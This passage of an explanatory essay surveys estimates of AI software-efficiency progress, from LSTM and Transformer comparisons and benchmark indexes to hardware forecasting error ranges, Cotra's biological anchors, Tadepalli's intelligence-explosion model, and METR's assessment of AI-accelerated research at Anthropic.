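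Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year but never changes its methods. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at the paper's constant factor of 2. A forecaster who finds rapid growth against an old baseline therefore can't assume that anyone is still inventing new methods.

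### Combined benchmark scores

Prediction error is convenient to measure, but users care about what a model can do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer to measuring this, but they go out of date quickly. Early models score zero on hard benchmarks and recent models get nearly everything right on easy ones, so no single benchmark covers a long period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between the two. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Researchers can use the scale to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests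 they took.

The estimate of the efficiency gain uses the relation between performance and computation given above. The value of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation share the same methods and training data but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. The software term b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

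Each generation contains only four models, and the result changes greatly with the choice of generation:

| Models used to estimate k | Gain per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed the gain is the same at every scale, because they lacked enough data to test this. If newer methods made k larger, as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggests, a single value of k would misstate the gain.

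### The falling price of a fixed score

Prices give evidence about a different kind of efficiency, the computation needed to run a model after training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The number of tokens matters because recent models often write long chains of reasoning, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

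Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and perhaps lower profits, rather than better software. To reduce the effect of profits, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computation. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, which they assumed to be about 1.3 times a year, leaving a gain of about 3 times a year.

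On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli estimates the software gain at 3.2 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. If hardware speed per dollar instead rose by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, the software gain would be about 2.8 times. The result depends less on the hardware estimate than on which score is held fixed. Before any adjustment for hardware, the price of reaching a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

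A gain of 3 times a year is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but this could be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the price trend mostly reflects distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model is cheap to run, but developers must first pay for the large one. Distillation can therefore cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance without making that level cheaper to reach for the first time.

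### Old and new training data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also retrained models, but varied the text as well as the methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

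At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 training text with the 2025 text increased training efficiency 12-fold, while replacing the training recipe increased it only 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset draws on a far larger crawl of the web, and its makers used a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

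The joint gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44, so the two overlap, much as the separate components did in the ablation experiments. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a text effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, but this doesn't mean that the savings in computation multiply.

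The choice of test matters here too. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the 2019 text. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions. The collections might have ranked differently on a test of legal or scientific knowledge.

### What each estimate holds fixed

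The table converts the main results to annual gains. The ranges are not comparable with each other because some are 95 percent intervals and others show how the result changes with an assumption.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Computation counted | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy | training | 1.7 times | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | accuracy in image recognition | training | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
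| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 | error in predicting text | training | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025, at the 2023 budget | error in predicting text, with an LSTM as baseline | training | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| The same study at 10^16 FLOP | the same | training | 1.3 times | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined benchmark score | training | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
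| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | score on GPQA Diamond | running the model, inferred from prices | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | average score on ten easy benchmarks | training, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.7 |

Summaries of this literature also vary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the interval in the 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper, gives 3 to 60 times a year.

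### Why the estimates disagree

Efficiency gains depend on scale, which explains some of the variation in these estimates. The two lowest rates for language models come from small training runs, and Patel and Han give scale as one reason their figure is below the 2024 estimate. Some of the components they tested are mainly meant to keep large networks stable during training, so small networks benefit little from them.

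Data quality can raise or lower the estimates. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better text, though he thinks algorithms have contributed more in recent years. This helps explain why Gundlach and colleagues, who trained all their models on the same text, found less progress than studies of published models, which include every improvement at once. But the gain from better text may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a large network has the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and that too little text harms it more than low-quality text does. Forethought cites a study that found filtering text harmful when training used enough computation.

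Efficiency gains are harder to measure when models train on text written by other models, because researchers must decide whether to count the computation used to train those other models. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training computation. Efficiency rose more than thirtyfold if researchers count only DistilBERT's training, but total computation went up if they also count BERT's. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but companies don't always disclose how they made their training data.

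Researchers also disagree over post-training, which covers everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, one of Epoch's studies found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. The study put the gain at roughly 10 times.

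The 2024 study excluded such gains, and the experiments on text prediction could not detect them. Studies that use benchmark scores include some of them, which is one reason their rates are higher. None of these studies measures post-training properly, because companies publish little about how much computation it takes. A reasoning model also uses more computation for every answer, so part of its apparent efficiency in training comes from moving computation from training to answering.

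Nobody has measured whether gains from post-training depend on scale. Forethought thinks they probably do, because a model has to solve some problems before there are any successes to reinforce, and small models rarely solve hard ones. This argument is plausible, but no data comparable to the LSTM and Transformer curves support it.

Unpublished methods affect each kind of study differently. Gundlach and colleagues could test only published inventions, and Patel and Han used only public recipes, so both would miss anything that companies kept secret. Studies of released models include the effects of unpublished methods, but they have to estimate how much computation the companies used. They also have to take k from models with public details, so a result about the whole industry depends on three generations of LLaMA.

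Statistics cannot resolve the last difficulty. An efficiency gain compares two ways of reaching the same result, but sometimes the old method cannot reach it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if an old method stops improving, the computation it would need is infinite and the gain is undefined. The same problem arose with the mixed-integer problems that no old solver could finish, but researchers could report those failures separately. A combined benchmark score records a new ability as a higher number, which the formula converts into some amount of extra computation for the old methods, even if no amount would have been enough.

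Patel and Han similarly argue of their own result that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computation usable, rather than because they saved computation. Without these designs, very large training runs would become unstable or run out of memory. A design might therefore show no gain at 10^19 FLOP and still make training at 10^26 FLOP possible.

### The case for using rough estimates

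Ho is aware of these problems but still thinks the estimates are useful. His best guess in February 2026 was that software efficiency, including post-training, improves by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He argues that several approaches all suggest yearly gains of a few times are possible, and he doubts this is a coincidence. He also cites one comparison that needs no elaborate statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the scores of related models, he estimates a yearly gain of 2 to 5 times.

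The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho acknowledges that the two main approaches share similar weaknesses. Many of the studies use overlapping sets of models, and Ho worked on several of the studies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mocks the idea that similar rates confirm each other when one is about running models and the others are about training them. Ho's estimate of 10 times a year is also well above the 2.1 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at the 2023 budget. He acknowledges this gap and says neither better data nor scale dependence clearly reconciles the two figures.

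His better argument is that a forecaster who counts only physical computation is still assuming that software efficiency grows by a factor of exactly 1 a year, which means no improvement, and almost every estimate is higher. A wide interval is better than a precise figure that is almost certainly too low, but it soon becomes too wide to be useful. Over three years, a range of 2 to 50 times a year compounds to a range of 8 to 125,000 times.

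Some of this uncertainty should take little computing power to reduce. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 chips, a model that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Ho says the project was short of computing power and would like someone to repeat the work at larger scales, with better data and post-training included. Even a modest increase in scale would show whether the LSTM and Transformer curves keep separating beyond 10^17 FLOP.

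## Forecasting models that need a number for software progress

A forecasting model needs a figure for software progress, even if the evidence supports only a very wide range. For hardware, forecasters can at least calculate how wide the range should be.

### Error ranges for hardware forecasts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple method for forecasting the cost of a technology. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

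y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is that year's shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, a bad year would have no effect on later ones.

The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error of the forecast, in logarithms, is

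K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimate of μ, which the forecaster repeats in every year of the forecast. The fraction in the middle allows for estimating K from limited data.

For example, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data on the price of a transistor, which gives 37 yearly changes. The drift μ was −0.50, a fall of 39 percent a year, and K was 0.24. The forecast for ten years ahead is therefore a fall by a factor of e^5, or 148. The expected squared error is 0.24² × 36/34 × (10 + 100/37) = 0.77. Its square root is 0.88, so the forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of e^0.88, or 2.4.

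That is a little optimistic, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Correcting for this raises the typical error to a factor of 3.3. The table gives corrected errors for several forecast horizons.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in price | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.2 |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 3.3 |
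| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 6.4 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by pretending to be at many past dates and forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from milk to DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the corrected formula predicted, though progress over the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

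The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no significant improvement over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

The formula makes the TOP500's slowdown after 2013 look less surprising. The old trend gives about 210 exaflops for November 2026, 95 times LineShine's score. But growth before 2013 was very uneven. On the June lists from 1998 to 2013, the record did not change in three years and rose about fivefold in another. The standard deviation K of those changes is 0.58, which gives a typical error of a factor of about 70 for a forecast from June 2013 to November 2026, only slightly less than the actual factor of 95.

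A trend line published with this range in 2013 would not have been badly wrong, but the range, from about 3 exaflops to about 15,000, would have been too wide to be much use for planning. Farmer and Lafond also tested their method on costs, not record speeds.

Forecasters can predict technological progress from cumulative production instead of the passage of time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that this improves forecasts only slightly. The two methods' errors are usually similar in direction and size.

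### Why software has no comparable series

These forecasting models depend on measuring the same thing every year. Farmer and Lafond call the search for invariant units a "ubiquitous problem" in technology forecasting. Electricity is a good case because a kilowatt-hour doesn't change, but television sets have improved too much to serve as a constant unit.

Software has the same problem as television sets. A forecaster would need to know how much computation each year's best methods required to reach one fixed result, but people stop measuring once a result becomes easy. The prices for reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond run only from April 2024 to November 2025, too short a period to give two yearly changes. The error formula needs at least four yearly changes, because with three it divides by zero.

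The 2024 study of language models fits one steady rate of progress to the eleven years it covers. Its confidence interval describes uncertainty about that average rate, not how much progress varied from year to year, which a forecaster needs for K.

Patel and Han's experiments come closest to a usable series. They measure six yearly changes, but only for small models, and the gain from a new method can depend on scale. Repeating the experiments every year with larger models would be expensive but would eventually produce a series that forecasters could use.

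### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast to combine hardware and software trends is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then forecast when someone could afford to train one.

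Cotra based the required amount on several comparisons with biology, termed "anchors" in the forecast. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP. The highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. For the other anchors, Cotra started from the size of the brain or the genome and extrapolated how much training a neural network of that size would need. Cotra weighted the anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

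Cotra's model had three trends that brought the date closer: spending on the largest training run would rise, a dollar would buy more computation, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She assumed that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years and that the computation needed would halve roughly every two to three years, each with an eventual limit.

Cotra's hardware assumption has been fairly accurate. It implies a 5.3-fold improvement over six years. Epoch AI's two estimates of the doubling time for AI chips, 2.6 and 1.7 years, imply 5-fold and 11.5-fold improvements over the same period. The forecast was therefore about right if the first estimate is correct, and too low by a factor of two if the second is.

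Cotra's assumed rate of software progress looks much too slow. It gives a 4-fold to 8-fold gain over six years. Patel and Han measured a gain of about 15-fold between 2019 and 2025, and their estimate is among the lowest for language models. The 2.7-fold yearly gain in the 2024 study would compound to almost 400-fold over the same length of time. Only the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for very small networks, 1.3-fold a year, is as low as Cotra's.

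Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition but assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on the image recognition benchmark and had no equivalent for transformative AI. This was a reasonable argument, but it turned out that researchers could get quick feedback on something fairly general by working on language models.

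An invented example shows how much the software figure matters. Suppose training a system takes a million times more computation than a laboratory can afford, and its budget stays fixed. A million is about 20 doublings. If hardware and software each double every two and a half years, together they supply 0.8 doublings a year, and the laboratory waits 25 years. Correcting the hardware rate to a doubling every 1.7 years shortens the wait to 20 years. Correcting the software rate instead, to a doubling every 8.4 months, shortens it to 11 years.

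More recent forecasts use higher rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year and training efficiency about 3-fold. It adds another factor of 3 for post-training and concludes that effective training computation grows more than 30-fold a year. On those figures, software accounts for about 60 percent of the doublings. Half of that share comes from the post-training figure, an informal estimate by Anthropic.

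### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued mainly that machines and brains use resources differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, and he thought a brain's computation was no better a guide. He also noted that Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

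Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to come from a method that hadn't been invented yet. Nobody knows how much computation that method would need. On this view, adding an algorithmic trend to the forecast doesn't solve the problem, because the trend measures how fast existing methods improve, which is a poor guide to what a new one would need.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, used the report to set a bound on the date of transformative AI rather than pinpoint it. He argued that if people could one day afford the computing power in the highest anchors, they could probably build transformative AI by brute force, even without a major new idea, and that a better method would only bring the date forward.

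The watt comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because computation is more closely related to performance than energy is. More training computation makes a neural network better at predicting text, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve, whereas more electricity doesn't make an old program any better at it. Each curve holds only for one family of methods, however.

The history of language models supports both sides. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much computation as a 2023 Transformer to reach the same prediction error. A forecaster in 2016 who assumed that LSTMs would remain the leading design would have overestimated the requirement by about that much. This is the kind of error Yudkowsky described, but it is also in the direction Karnofsky expected, since the new method reduced the computation needed.

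That defence does not apply to the low anchors. Google's language model PaLM used more than 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and had nowhere near the importance of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. A hardware comparison can therefore help estimate the latest date by which something will probably be possible, but it is much weaker evidence for a particular arrival date or for ruling out an earlier one.

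### Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion

Cotra's model assumes that software improves at a steady rate. But AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. Tadepalli models whether this could cause a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

The force working against an explosion is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can remove duplicated passages from their training text only once. If A is the level of AI technology and R is research output, progress follows

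dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ sets the overall speed. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the more research each further percentage improvement takes.

Tadepalli separates two effects of better AI on research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computation does on those tasks. Earlier models combined the two in one number. That implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

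An explosion needs both kinds of improvement. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that people still have to do hold everything else up. If only capability rises, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and there are no more AI workers than before. The condition for efficiency is

growth in efficiency / growth in research input > 1

Each doubling of research input has to yield more than one doubling of efficiency. Otherwise, each round of progress provides less research input than the next round requires.

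Tadepalli measures both rates in log points, where a rate of g a year multiplies a quantity by e^g each year. Judging by staff numbers at leading laboratories, research input grew by about 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4-fold. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates, all from studies of existing methods. The last column shows whether each estimate would pass the test by itself.

| Source of the estimate | Log points per year | Growth per year | Weight | Ratio to research input |
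|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 1.17 | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 0.99 | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training for image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5 times | | 1.07 |

The price estimate gets the most weight because the model concerns the cost of running AI researchers, not training them. This estimate also covers the shortest period.

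The capability condition uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and converts it into a share of research tasks using an assumption about how working hours divide between short and long tasks. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

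Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of all draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only represent the published evidence.

The rate of efficiency progress had a 95 percent range of 0.42 to 2.02. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The rest comes from interactions between efficiency progress and those inputs. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

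Over five years, efficiency grows about 8-fold at the low end of the range (e^(5 × 0.42)), about 100-fold at the average and about 24,000-fold at the high end. The ends differ by a factor of 3,000. Epoch AI's two growth rates for hardware, 30 and 49 percent a year, give 3.7-fold and 7.3-fold increases over the same period.

Even this range is too narrow, because Tadepalli calculates its width by averaging the uncertainty of each source, which ignores how much the sources disagree. The estimate of 0.09 has a sixth of the weight, yet it is so far below 0.42 that the model gives it almost no probability. If the model instead drew from each source in proportion to its weight, the low end of the five-year range would fall from 8-fold to less than 1.5-fold. By a rough calculation, the chance of meeting the efficiency condition would rise only from 56 to 57 percent.

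Whether 0.09 belongs in the average is also debatable. Gundlach and colleagues reached it by leaving out both the change from LSTMs to Transformers and better proportions of text to model size. The version of their paper that Tadepalli used gives a total gain of 6,930-fold for the same period, or 0.80. Replacing 0.09 with 0.80 raises the average to about 1.04 and the ratio to about 1.2. Using only the three training estimates, as Tadepalli has them, gives a ratio of about 0.8 and changes the central case from an explosion to a slowdown.

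The ratio's denominator, the growth of research inputs, is uncertain too. Staff at the leading laboratories more than doubled each year, but research staff across the whole sector grew by about 23 percent. If researchers elsewhere contribute as much to progress, the ratio exceeds 4. If the computation used for experiments counts as a research input, the ratio falls to 0.8. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model but acknowledges that a shortage of computation to run them could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

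### Progress measured by capability scores

Laboratories have data that could narrow these ranges. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of it for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

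The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale using Ho and colleagues' method. According to an online entry titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

On this index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for this gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

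METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The finding is therefore relevant to software progress, but the index doesn't measure efficiency, and converting it into efficiency gives strange results.

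On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, software added about 0.30 points a year and training computation about 0.27. If Anthropic's earlier progress divided in the same way, and its total then doubled while computation contributed no more than before, software's contribution would have nearly tripled, to 0.87 points a year. By Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency growth would have risen from 6-fold a year to about 180-fold. That figure reflects the formula more than Anthropic's actual progress, because nobody has tested whether the older methods could have reached the new scores with 180 times the computation, or with any amount.

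Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The second redaction is unfortunate because Tadepalli's model leaves out bottlenecks.

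Small differences in the estimate can also matter a great deal. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

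By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, although AI was automating some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

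The difference may be between the companies themselves or only between their indexes. Each index is an internal scale with its own selection of tests, so growth could double on one without doubling on the other. DeepMind's account also changed quickly. In a November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

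Time horizons avoid the problem of an arbitrary scale because their unit is human working time. But they require timing people on the tasks, which is expensive when the tasks are long. In the version Tadepalli used, METR had estimated 31 tasks at eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

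That November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks with answers that a program can check are the easiest to train models on and the easiest to include in an index. A fast-rising score may therefore overstate progress in the parts of research that depend on judgment.

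### Testing advice for forecasters

One simple rule that might have prevented some errors in older forecasts is to name the hardware quantity being forecast. Since 2013 the TOP500 record has doubled about every two years, while leading AI clusters have doubled in well under a year by one fitted trend, so a forecast of "hardware growth" could be right for one and wrong for the other. Even with this rule, forecasters could have chosen a quantity that later stopped mattering, and few people in 2000 had reason to ask about 8-bit arithmetic.

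Forecasters should also count installed machines, rather than planned ones, when they describe progress so far. Bostrom's remark that hardware was ahead of schedule relied on IBM's plan for Blue Gene, which missed its target. Plans are still useful for forecasting because large machines take years to build, and some, such as Blue Gene/L, arrive on time. Satellite images of half-built data centres are better evidence about next year than any trend line. Forecasters could record how late such projects usually are and adjust for it.

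The equivalent rule for software is harder to follow, because a company may use a model for months before anyone outside can test it. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Unlike IBM's plan, these models already exist, but outsiders have to trust the company's scores.

Cotra's forecast would have benefited more from a wide distribution for software progress than from a better central guess. Cotra spread the required computation over many orders of magnitude but gave algorithmic progress a much narrower range of rates. Even the fastest of these, a halving of required computation every two years, is 0.35 log points a year, below Tadepalli's range. A distribution wide enough to predict between 8-fold and 24,000-fold progress can't help a government decide when to act. But researchers can still use it to decide what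 to measure next, and it stops planners from treating one convenient rate as settled.

Using several measures helps only if the differences between them stay visible. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is useful because it appears next to the 1.9 for Anthropic, so readers can ask why the two differ. An average would have hidden the difference. Tadepalli's average of 0.92 does hide such differences, because it combines the cost of running models, the cost of training them, and a measure that excludes the largest inventions. Running the forecasting model separately with each estimate, as in the last column of the table above, takes little extra work and shows which choice determines the result.

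The hardest rule to follow is not to give a factor more weight because it is easy to measure. Moravec and Bostrom could extrapolate computer speed, so their predicted dates depended mainly on it. Tadepalli's calculation partly corrects for this by ranking inputs by how much they affect the answer. The poorly measured rate of efficiency progress accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty, while the growth of time horizons, for which METR has published a narrow interval, accounts for almost none. But the model leaves out computation for experiments, so the calculation attributes no uncertainty to it.
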